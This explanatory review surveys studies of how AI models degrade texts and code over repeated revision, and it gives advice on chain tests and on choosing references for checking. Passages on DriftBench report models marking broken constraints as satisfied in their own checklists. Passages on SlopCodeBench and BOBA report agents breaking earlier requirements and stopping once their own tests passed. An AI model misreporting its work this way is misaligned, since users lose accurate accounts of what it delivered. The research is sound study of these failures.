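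The results of one round often didn't predict the results of many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic output than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine rounds Llama's output was much less toxic. The first ten rounds were more useful for prediction. Perez and colleagues used them to estimate attractor positions and judged by eye that the estimates matched the results after 50 rounds reasonably well.

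### A hundred rounds of translation

A text's toxicity and length can stay the same while its facts change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured factual changes as models translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used 150 short texts each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, and compared the new English version with the original after every round. One measure, FActScore, breaks a text into separate claims and uses a judge model to find the share that the original supports.

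Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did most of the translating. On the news articles, Llama's factual score fell about 4.5 times as steeply with Thai as with French, and Mistral's more than five times as steeply. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. French also shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training.

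One of the Thai chains began with a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. By the hundredth, the bus had become a small car. The number 50,000 was still there after the driver, the slabs and the original currency had disappeared. Comparing version 100 with version 50 would show that the vehicle had changed, but not that the original story was about a lorry driver being fined.

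Most of the damage can come early. In the hardest test, each round translated the text into French, Thai, Chinese and German, then back into English, with the work split randomly between the two models. The original supported only about 5% of the claims after ten rounds and 4% after 100.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the degradation, using 30 news articles and Llama, with French as the translation language. They tried lowering the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. Near zero, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At 1.0, the highest setting they tried, it fell fastest and kept falling. They also tried a stricter translation prompt, which preserved more of the facts and wording than a loose one. They call some degradation inevitable, but the low-temperature result shows that it doesn't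 have to keep growing. The models they tested were small, and GPT-5.5 kept scientific abstracts much more stable in the polishing experiment of Wu and colleagues.

### Paraphrases that repeat in cycles

Geng and colleagues found repetition with randomness turned off, but it can also appear with randomness on. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. In one chain, "safeguard to prevent" became "protection to stop" and then "safeguard to prevent" again.

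They measured this by comparing every version $x_t$ with the version two rounds earlier and averaging the differences:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \text{average of } d(x_t, x_{t-2})$$

Here $d$ is the share of the text that someone would have to edit to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83. On longer passages, polishing scored 0.86 and ordinary paraphrasing scored 0.80.

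The cycles were hard to break. They continued when the researchers switched randomly between four prompts and when they alternated between four models. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.67. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round had little effect, but swapping words around had more. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense.

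The cycles may come partly from the study's design. At each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable, which favours the model's usual phrasing. Picking one of the ten at random weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning. The models with the strongest cycles also tended to keep more of the meaning, so the cycles aren't evidence of growing factual error.

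A step check would find new wording every time, as with the looping drafts in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. In another test, the researchers showed the model both the previous and current versions and asked for something different from both. The chain moved to a three-step cycle. The model was given the extra version to avoid, so access to earlier text doesn't by itself make a model preserve it.

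### How far the instructions shape the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that when experiments use groups of language models to stand in for human society, the instructions often produce the behaviour that researchers then report as natural. The paper reviews 576 simulations. Six recent models judged, on average, that about half of the prompts steered the result, but their judgements agreed only moderately with human ones, so the exact share is uncertain.

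The researchers tested the objection on an earlier telephone game with a chain of 15 language-model agents. Each agent put the message it received into its own words for the next. The original study had told the agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The new experiment kept that instruction in one version, removed it in another and told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible in a third. The researchers then measured how similar in meaning each message was to the original message.

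The similarity fell significantly faster without the accuracy instruction, with an estimated difference of 0.011. The paper also reports no statistical difference between chains with no instruction and chains told to be inaccurate, but this doesn't establish that the two behaved alike. The estimated difference between them was larger, at 0.044 (p = 0.079), and may have missed the usual significance threshold because it was noisier.

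The objection is serious for anyone using language models to learn about human rumours. It applies less to checking AI revisions, and the paper exempts studies only of how a group of machines behaves. A company that tells its model to preserve every figure wants to know what happens under that instruction. Instructions also made a large difference in Perez and colleagues' three tasks and in the translation chains, so a result from one prompt may not carry over to another.

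### Running a chain test

Anyone planning to use a model for repeated revision can run a similar experiment on their own material before relying on it.

1. Choose 20 or more sample texts that resemble the real work. Include some with exceptions, unusual names and carefully hedged claims, because familiar material tends to survive better.
2. List what has to survive in each text before running anything. In a contract this might be the deadline, the rate of any penalty and the wording that binds each side.
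3. Use the same model, instruction and temperature as in the real work, for at least as many rounds. Run about five chains per text, since random word choice can make one chain unusually good or bad.
4. Save every version and compare it with the original. For each item on the list, record the first round in which it is missing or altered, then compare that version with the previous one to find the edit responsible.

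A program can check numbers and exact phrases, but a person or a second model has to judge whether a promise has become weaker. Suppose someone runs 20 supply contracts through five chains each, asking for clearer wording every time. These invented results show how many of the 100 chains still have each feature intact:

| Feature | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery deadline | 100 | 99 | 98 |
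| Rate of the late-delivery payment | 99 | 90 | 78 |
| Wording that binds the supplier | 93 | 61 | 40 |

The binding wording is lost first, so it should be at the top of the specification, or a program could copy it back from the original after each round. The loss of the payment rate is easier to overlook. In a typical round, only 2% or 3% of the chains that still have the rate lose it, so a step check on a single round would seldom find a problem, but after ten rounds 22 of the 100 chains have lost it.

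A feature that survives in all 100 chains could still be lost in another. If the chains are independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. It could be higher if chains that start from the same text tend to fail together.

The next step is to repeat the test with one change at a time, such as a lower temperature, a stricter instruction or the original text included in every prompt. Including the original should help if the model uses it, but Kruthof's experiments suggest that some models barely respond to reminders. It's also worth keeping a list of authorised changes for the comparison, and testing the actual sequence of requests if the real work will involve more than one kind, as in long editing tasks.

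## Choosing what to check against

A chain test shows what a model tends to lose, but users still have to decide what to compare each new version with. They should decide before the first revision, because an original or a record of approvals is hard to reconstruct later.

In an invented example, a hospital team wants to test whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, and its grant allows at most €40,000. The original plan follows 400 patients for six months at €80 per patient, or €32,000 in total. A nurse phones any patient who misses two appointments in a row. The team also writes a one-page specification that requires the study to spend no more than €40,000 and follow at least 400 patients for at least six months. The team then asks a language model to improve the plan over ten rounds.

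In round 2, the team approves a nine-month follow-up. In round 5, it asks for patient interviews, and the model adds €10,000 worth of them, which brings the total to €42,000. In round 7, the model drops the nurse's phone calls while shortening the text. In round 10, it only rewrites the introduction. The result of checking version 10 depends heavily on the reference:

| Reference | Nine-month follow-up | Interviews | Lost phone calls |
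|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flags an approved change | Flags an approved change | Finds the loss |
| Specification | Accepts it | Finds the overspending | Misses the loss |
| Original plus a log of authorised changes | Accepts it | Accepts them, unless someone adds up the cost | Finds the loss |
| Version 9 | Shows no difference | Shows no difference | Shows no difference |

### When each reference fits

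Checking against the original works best when the result should be the same thing in another form, such as a translation or a tidier program that must behave as before. This check covers details nobody thought to list, like the phone calls. However, a reviewer who has to dismiss dozens of approved differences may also dismiss a real error.

A specification is better when most of the content is allowed to change. A completely different study would pass a check against the team's page as long as it met the three limits. But an out-of-date specification can lead to good work being rejected. If the funder raises the grant to €45,000 and nobody updates the page, a €42,000 plan will fail the check even though the funder would pay for it.

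Checking against the original plus a log is worth the extra work on long jobs, especially when several people can approve changes or mistakes are expensive. But it wrongly rejects any change that someone approved in conversation but forgot to log. Entries also need precise wording, since "add interviews for up to €8,000" catches the overspending that "add interviews" would let through. For pictures, an edit contract can do a similar job by listing what may change and what must stay. If the log grows too long to use, the team can make a later approved version the new reference, though this has its own risks.

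Checking against the previous version is enough for a short job, or for a round that starts from text the team has already checked. However, it can make a repair look like a mistake. If the model puts the phone calls back in round 11 without being asked, a reviewer who sees only versions 10 and 11 may reject them as an unwanted addition.

### Dividing the work between references

Most long jobs need several of these checks. The original and the log show whether the plan has kept what it should. The previous version shows whether the latest round made progress, and the specification shows whether the plan still serves its purpose within its limits. In the notation used earlier, the team accepts version $x_t$ if

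$$\Delta(x_0, x_t) \setminus A_t = \varnothing, \qquad J(x_t) = 1, \qquad x_t \succ x_{t-1}$$

The first condition means no unauthorised differences remain. $A_t$ can include whole classes of change, such as any rewording that keeps the meaning. The second condition means the plan meets every constraint in the specification. The third condition means the new version is better than the last one at whatever the user most recently asked for.

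Version 10 fails the first condition because of the phone calls and the second because it is €2,000 over budget, though its introduction may well be better than version 9's. The team asked for the interviews, so the log and the specification now conflict. Someone has to decide whether to make the interviews cheaper or ask for more money.

### Comparing three versions at once

Programmers have long used a form of this approach to combine changes. Suppose one copy of the plan has 400 patients and another has 450. You can't tell from the two copies alone whether someone raised the number or lowered it. If the version they both came from has 400, someone raised it in the second copy.

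The manual for Git, the most widely used system for tracking versions of code, describes a three-way merge of a base, usually the original, and two modified versions. If only one modified version changes a passage, Git keeps that change. If both change the same lines, Git reports a conflict and leaves the choice to the user. By default, the report shows only the two competing passages. Hamano (2008), in *git-merge documentation*, pointed out that this hides the original text and described another format that includes it.

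To check an AI revision, the team can run a three-way comparison with the original as the base, a copy with only the authorised changes as one side, and the AI's version as the other. Any change that appears only on the AI's side is possible drift. The AI has lost or reversed any change that appears only on the authorised side. The team needs to read these differences rather than simply merge the files, because an ordinary merge automatically accepts a change made on only one side and would delete the nurse's phone calls without reporting a conflict.

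GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, uses a related comparison for pull requests, which are proposals to change a project. According to GitHub's *Branches*, the site compares the latest version of the proposal with the last version it had in common with the main project. Twenty small edits by an AI agent therefore appear as one total change. If GitHub compared the proposal with the current main project, the list of differences would change whenever somebody else updated it.

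Comparing lines of text can miss conflicts in meaning. Suppose a colleague raises the number of patients from 400 to 450, while the AI separately raises the cost per patient from €80 to €90. Each change alone brings the total to €36,000. If the two figures are far enough apart in the file, Git will normally combine them without reporting a conflict, and the plan will cost €40,500.

*Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) proposes a rule that compares what programs return instead of their text. Let $O_i$, $A_i$, $B_i$ and $M_i$ be the $i$-th result of the base, the two variants and the merged program. Then

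$$A_i \neq O_i \Rightarrow M_i = A_i, \qquad B_i \neq O_i \Rightarrow M_i = B_i$$

Both variants changed the plan's total cost from €32,000 to €36,000. If we treat that total as a result, the merged total must also be €36,000, so €40,500 breaks the rule.

Line-based merging can also report conflicts where there are none. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) distinguishes true conflicts from false ones, in which the edits overlap in the text but are logically compatible. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) shows that even edits separated by many unchanged lines can conflict if those lines repeat. It also notes that a correct merge has no clear definition.

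### Specifications in software development

In spec-driven development, programmers write a specification before an AI agent writes the code. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the specification as the "source of truth", which teams use to generate the code or to verify it. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and treats the code as replaceable, since an agent can generate it again. It recommends that reviewers audit the specification instead of every line of code. However, any mistake in the specification could then pass into every version of the program.

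*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how people use the method, based on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and an analysis of 266 active software projects. Most participants reported that code and specification diverged, either because the agent departed from the specification while writing the code or because someone later changed the code without updating the specification.

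For example, a specification may require a login session to expire after 30 minutes while the program allows 60. A check can reveal the mismatch but not which side is wrong. The code needs fixing if the agent made a mistake, but the specification needs updating if the team later decided on 60. A record of the team's decision would show which one to change.

OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, keeps such a record. It has a current specification for each part of a program and a separate file for each change. When a change is complete, the tool merges it into the specification and archives the file. The projects contained 19,067 archived changes and 6,644 current specifications. This system is close to an original plus a log, but AI agents wrote most of the archived records, which tend to describe what changed without explaining why. A large archive can also mislead an agent that reads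 old intentions as current ones.

The amount of detail in a specification affects how long it stays useful. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of specifications, and 77.6% included details of how to build the program, often function or file names. These details go out of date when someone reorganises the code, even if the program behaves as before. The hospital team has a similar reason to put its spending limit in the specification and leave the choice of interview software to the plan.

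Participants mostly described checking the code when a change was finished, and rarely afterwards. One said that a tool's verification command worked only about half the time. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes a stricter system that blocks a change from entering the main code while the code and specification do not match. Someone then has to deal with every mismatch the system detects, but it can still miss code that fits an ambiguous requirement in a way nobody intended.

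### Models that can restate a limit and still break it

A model can violate a specification even when it has access to it. Kruthof tested this in a benchmark called DriftBench, using 38 research briefs from 24 fields. The briefs contained 234 hard constraints, such as spending limits and minimum sample sizes. Kruthof instructed the models to refuse any refinement that would break a constraint and to end every answer with a checklist of the constraints.

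Seven models worked on each brief under four conditions: a single proposal, six turns with neutral prompts, six turns under pressure to improve the proposal, and six turns under the same pressure with two reminders of the brief. There were two runs per combination, for a total of 2,116 after a few exclusions. Pressure had a larger effect than the number of turns. The models stretched or broke a constraint in 33% of single-turn proposals, 31% of those written after neutral prompts and 53% of those written under pressure.

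After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to repeat the constraints. The model could still read the brief there, so it did not need to have memorised them. After Kruthof removed a length limit that had cut off many of Gemini Pro's answers, every model could repeat the constraints with at least 80% accuracy by the fifth turn of the pressure runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the model passed this test but its final proposal still stretched or broke a constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the proposals written under pressure.

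| Model | Pressure, Opus judge | Pressure, GPT-5.4 judge | Pressure with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 92.1% |

In the last column, GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet and Opus judged the others, so the right comparison for Sonnet's 86.8% is 98.7%. Part of that figure comes from answers that hit a length limit. Among Sonnet's complete final answers, the rate fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20. The reminders had little effect on Gemini Pro, Flash-Lite or Llama.

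The two judges produced different failure rates, but under both, pressure made proposals follow the constraints less closely. These rates include mild cases. In about nine in ten of the failures under the Opus judge, the proposal stretched a constraint or handled it ambiguously without clearly breaking it.

Human ratings suggest the Opus judge was too lenient. Kruthof and three volunteers found at least one clear violation in 2 of 26 single-turn proposals and 15 of 41 written under pressure. Of the 486 constraints that both people and a model judge checked, the people found 61 stretched or broken and the model found 26. Only the model judge saw the proposals' closing checklists, which may explain part of the gap.

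Those checklists did not help find the failures. Among the five commercial models, 229 stretched or broken constraints appeared in the models' own final checklists. The models marked 223 of them as met and flagged none as a problem.

In one run, the brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents from a study of measles. Flash-Lite's first proposal set the limit at 1,000, and the error remained in the final version, where the checklist marked the constraint as satisfied. Yet the model gave the correct figure when asked to repeat the constraints after the fifth turn. Comparing the final proposal with the first or the previous one would have missed the error, because all three had the same limit, and only a comparison with the brief would have revealed it.

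A specification in the model's context is therefore an instruction, and someone still has to check the result against it. Warning the model may not be enough. Kruthof had GPT-5.4-mini name any broken constraints after each of the first five turns. Flash-Lite's failure rate fell from 76% to 50%, but the other three models tested showed no clear improvement. All seven models in the main experiment are now old, and newer ones may do better. The hospital team should still add up the cost of each plan and reject any version over €40,000. Models broke or stretched spending and other resource limits more often than any other type of constraint, in about 26% of checks under pressure, although the briefs contained only seven such limits.

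A program can do some of this checking. Kruthof found that 104 of the 234 constraints contained numbers that a program could look for. But finding "€40,000" in a plan may only mean that the model repeated the limit. To check that the plan stays within the limit, the program has to find the actual costs and add them up.

### When the original gives the wrong instructions

A fixed original can be the wrong thing to work from when each edit changes what the next one can act on. This happens when AI agents edit their *context*, the text they can read while working. During a long programming task, the context fills with files, test results and earlier decisions. *Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to delete blocks of this text, shorten them or add notes. The method, Native Context Editing, raised one model's average success rate on four sets of programming and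 terminal tasks from 48.3% to 53.9% and used 36% fewer tokens.

The training examples came from recordings of agents that had not edited their context. A teacher model went through each recording and decided what the agent should have removed or shortened. For 40 recordings, the researchers compared showing the teacher the original history for every decision with showing it the context as its own earlier edits had left it.

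Of the 4,229 edits made from the original history, 810 targeted a block that was already gone, and 95% of the recordings had at least one such edit. There were none with the updated context. The mismatch grew quickly in a larger set of recordings, where a median of 37% of the original history was no longer in the agent's context by the fifth round of editing. The hospital team would have the same problem if someone read the original plan while giving instructions for version 10 and asked for cuts the model had already made.

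These results concern faults in the training examples, and the researchers didn't compare the success of agents trained on each kind. The results do show that an editor needs the current version to decide what to do next, but that it is a poor guide to what has been lost. Even with the updated context, the teacher in 15 of the 40 recordings deleted information that the agent later used, compared with 16 when it worked from the original history. To limit such losses, Deng and colleagues had another teacher read each complete recording and mark when each block stopped being useful. A final audit then rejected edits that removed details mentioned again later in the recording.

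## Checking documents and code against the original

Laban and colleagues' DELEGATE-52 benchmark consists of the paired edits they used to separate errors from authorised changes. It tests long editing jobs in 52 fields, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation, without needing a correct answer for every step.

### Ten round trips

The benchmark has 310 sets of real files. Each set contains a main document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that none of the edits need. A test runs like this:

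1. The model receives the files and an instruction, such as converting the amounts in a ledger to euros.
2. In a new session, it receives the result and the inverse instruction, which asks for the original currency again.
3. A program scores the returned document against the original.
4. The returned document goes into the next pair of edits, with any errors still in it.

Ten round trips make 20 edits. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs, so some pairs come up more than once. After an even number of edits $k$, the score is

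$$\text{score}_k = \mathrm{sim}(x_0, x_k)$$

Each field has its own similarity function, sim. For recipes, a program first sorts the text into ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg makes no difference.

The table shows eight of the 19 models. Its last column shows where each would have ended if every round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first did.

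| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 35.8% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 35.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | under 1% |

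Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models met it (17 of 19). Models generally did better on code and other highly structured files than on ordinary prose.

Scores after one round trip did not reliably predict scores after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started less than half a point apart and finished almost 16 points apart. Gemini 3 Flash started well behind Mistral Large 3 and finished level with it. The three best models after one round trip were also the three best after ten, but early scores would have been little help in choosing between two models that started close together.

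### Why the losses slow down

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the average document in the first round trip. At that rate, it would have kept about 56% ($0.943^{10}$) after ten. It actually kept 71.5%, an average loss of 3.3% per round trip.

Repetition explains some of the difference. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues repeated a single pair of edits ten times, and GPT-5.4 finished with 87.1%, compared with 66.9% for varied pairs on the same documents. A model seems to make most of its errors the first time it does a particular kind of edit. A job of twenty different requests could therefore do more damage than the main results suggest.

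Averaging over very different documents also slows the apparent loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two-thirds of documents never lose anything and the rest lose 17.1% in every round trip. The average after one round trip is

$$\frac{2 + 0.829}{3} = 0.943$$

and after ten it is

$$\frac{2 + 0.829^{10}}{3} = 0.718$$

These are close to GPT-5.4's actual scores, even though each document's rate of loss stays constant. The slowdown in the average is therefore no reason to expect a damaged document to stop getting worse.

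Real damage was uneven too, with most of it coming from occasional drops of at least ten points in one round trip. For GPT-5.4, 14% of runs had such a failure in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 6.5% and 38%. A team that tries a model on a few short jobs could easily see no serious failure and still run into one in a longer job.

The type of damage also depended on the model. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The rest was content that was present but wrong. Comparing word counts can catch a deleted paragraph but not a wrong figure.

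Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its main score from 71.5% to 77.8%, so it helps to give a model only the files it needs.

### What the benchmark doesn't measure

The paper's title, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, led to a lot of discussion about whether people should trust AI with their files. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test of work done with little human checking. The benchmark measures whether content survives, but not whether users get what they want or whether AI is useful at work. The notes add that commercial products can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps and by using tools made for a particular kind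 of file.

The original study included a version with tools for reading files, writing them and running code. The four models tested with these tools did worse than without them, and GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The setup was basic, and GPT-5.4 still wrote out the new file itself in about half of its edits. The result shows that access to tools isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about a product that forces the model to make small, checked changes.

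The method also can't show whether an error happened during the original edit or when undoing it, and it leaves out edits with no exact inverse, such as improving the style. A judge model found that the tested model had carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six. A half-finished edit is usually easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

All 19 models in the study are now old. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the study's version of GPT-4o and had a final score of 71.5%, up from GPT-4o's 14.7%, so current models probably do better. Some much newer models have been tested on code, and their errors still build up over a series of requests.

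### Faithful edits, altered arguments

Most real edits are meant to leave a lasting change, which makes drift harder to separate from improvement. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to suggest edits to abusive, unclear or unserious arguments from online debates. Each edit applied to a single sentence, and a writer could accept or reject it separately. They then ran 225 arguments through the model for 11 rounds, with no human approval between rounds.

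An edit counted as close to its input if the new sentence was at least as similar to the old one as in 99% of human edits. The share of edits that passed this test fell from 91.5% in the first round to 84.7% in the last. The similarity between the whole argument and the original fell much further, from 0.742 after the first round to 0.499 after the last, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

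Some of that change was intended, since removing insults from an argument alters its meaning at least slightly. The share of arguments that a classifier rated as appropriate rose by 24 percentage points. But Ziegenbein and colleagues concluded that repeated editing pushed the texts towards generic politeness and away from what the writers had meant.

Three English speakers compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality and ranked the version from the eleventh round first 82% of the time. Asking reviewers which version is better is therefore a poor way to find out whether the meaning has changed. They need to see the original beside the new version and be asked whether the two mean the same thing.

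### Why similarity scores and model judges miss damage

The count of insertions, deletions and replacements used earlier, called *edit distance*, treats all characters alike, so a serious error can score better than a harmless change. In a recipe of 1,000 characters, changing "200 g" of butter to "800 g" ruins the cake, but it takes only one replacement and leaves the text 99.9% the same. Changing "200 g" to "0.2 kg" keeps the amount the same, but it takes four edits and leaves the text 99.6% the same.

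Other measures use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, used embeddings to define separate measures for change from the first version and change from the previous one. If $V_t$ is the embedding of version $t$ and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, then

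$$\text{drift from origin}_t = 1 - \cos(V_1, V_t)$$

$$\text{volatility}_t = 1 - \cos(V_{t-1}, V_t)$$

Both measures are zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The first includes authorised changes, so it covers more than drift as defined here.

Suppose each revision turns the embedding by 10 degrees in the same direction. The volatility is 0.015 each time, which looks negligible. After six revisions, the embedding has turned by 60 degrees and its distance from the original is 0.5, but the six volatilities add up to only 0.09. This is possible because the distance measure, like KL divergence, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

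Even a comparison with the original can miss serious damage if it uses embeddings. Javaji and colleagues asked four models to improve their answers to 50 programming problems over 12 turns. When asked to make the code faster, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of the problems at the first turn. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to almost zero by the fourth turn, while the embeddings barely changed. After the first turn, the models saw only their own latest answer and a short request, so they no longer had the task description. Some of the failed code may have been reasonable code that no longer did what the tests required.

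To test general measures, Laban and colleagues compared them with their own field-specific programs on 9,851 documents that models had returned. They reported rank correlations between the scores, which are 1 if two methods put the documents in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The best alternative, having GPT-5.4 judge the similarity, had a correlation of 0.63, which fell to 0.47 among documents whose length was within 20% of the original's. Edit distance had a correlation of about 0.4.

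Edit distance penalised harmless rewording and reordering, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained important errors. This comparison depends on the accuracy of the field-specific programs, which may miss some errors themselves. But they can compare specific details, such as two quantities of butter, which an overall score can't do.

### Fixing more than the bug

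Edit distance works better when the right amount of change is known. The researchers behind *When Models Edit Too Much* put one or two small faults into each of 400 working Python functions. Undoing the faults is the smallest repair, and in half the cases it changes a single token. If $C$ is the faulty function, $G$ the smallest repair and $M$ the model's repair, the excess change is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

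where $d$ is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer function. If a function has 100 tokens, the smallest repair replaces one and the model replaces 30, the excess is $0.30 - 0.01 = 0.29$.

In one case, a one-line change was enough to fix the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both repairs passed all five tests. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of successful repairs. When they reached a verdict on which repair was more faithful to the original, it agreed with the excess score about 97% of the time. In a sample of 100 large edits, reviewers judged 82% of the clear cases unnecessary and the rest valid alternative fixes.

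Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible, cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings. Training with rewards could reduce it further, to 0.050 on types of fault the model had not seen in training.

The study tested single repairs to short functions, so it doesn't show how unnecessary changes build up. But in any long job, such changes create work for the next reviewer. Someone who compares the latest code with the original has to read all 60 added lines to find the one that mattered, and may overlook a harmful change among them.

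### Security flaws over ten rounds

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of C and Java code in which automatic tools and expert reviewers had found no security flaws. They had GPT-4o revise each piece ten times under four kinds of instruction, with no human changes between rounds. After every round, they checked the code again with automatic tools and by hand.

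| Instruction | Flaws found over all rounds | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Just improve it | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average number of flaws per sample rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Shukla and colleagues also report that critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. That increase must be relative to early rounds, since the originals had no known flaws.

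One function managed memory safely until GPT-4o revised it. In the first round, the model removed a check on the size of the data to make the code run faster. By the third, the code was reusing memory unsafely, and by the seventh the model had written its own memory system, which could use memory after releasing it. By then, only a comparison with the original would have shown that the size check was missing.

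The number of flaws also rose as the code became more complex, which may partly explain why requests for new features did so badly. Asking for better security was much safer but still introduced flaws, often because the model misused encryption or replaced standard components with its own. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), another experiment with GPT-4o, followed 96 chains of revisions and found a degradation rate of 28.6% even when the prompts asked for stronger security. GPT-4o is now a very old model, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models.

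### Building on earlier code

Programs usually grow through new requests, and each new version has to keep doing what the earlier ones did. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. One problem was to write a search tool for Python files, then extend it to two more languages, then add new kinds of search. At each later stage, the agent started with its own earlier code but no memory of writing it, and it never saw the tests.

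GPT-5.5 did best. Its code passed all the tests for the latest request at 28.1% of the stages, but it also passed all the tests from earlier stages at only 14.8%. Nearly half of the versions that met the latest request had broken an earlier requirement or never met it. No agent completed every stage of any problem.

The code also became harder to maintain. Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in very complicated functions. They give each function $f$ a weight

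$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{complexity}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where complexity counts the possible paths through the function. Their *erosion* score is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with complexity 12 and 100 lines weighs 120, and one with complexity 4 and 25 lines weighs 20. If a program contains only these two, its erosion is 120/140, or 86%.

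Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-run projects, and it rose about five times as fast per stage in the agents' runs. Instructions to avoid bloated code made the agents' initial code cleaner but didn't generally slow the later decline. With GPT-5.5, the instructions reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which all tests passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tests would not have revealed the erosion, because tangled code can still give the right answers.

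Newer models have the same basic problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of real Python projects. After each request, hidden tests checked the new behaviour and everything from the earlier requests. The agents didn't see the results and went on to the next request whether or not the tests had passed. On average, 51% of attempts ended with a program that passed every test. The figure was 67% for Claude Opus 5.5, 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% for Claude Opus 4.8.

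Even low failure rates add up over 20 requests. Between 3% and 6% of requests introduced a new failure, depending on the model. If nothing else changed, a chain would have between a 29% ($0.94^{20}$) and a 54% ($0.97^{20}$) chance of having no failures. The actual share of chains without a failure ranged from 28% to 56%.

Opus 5.5 completed the next request almost as often on its own code (95.9%) as on human code (96.5%), as long as its own code had passed its tests. When three or more earlier requests had failed, its success rate fell to 78%. The agents usually stopped work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

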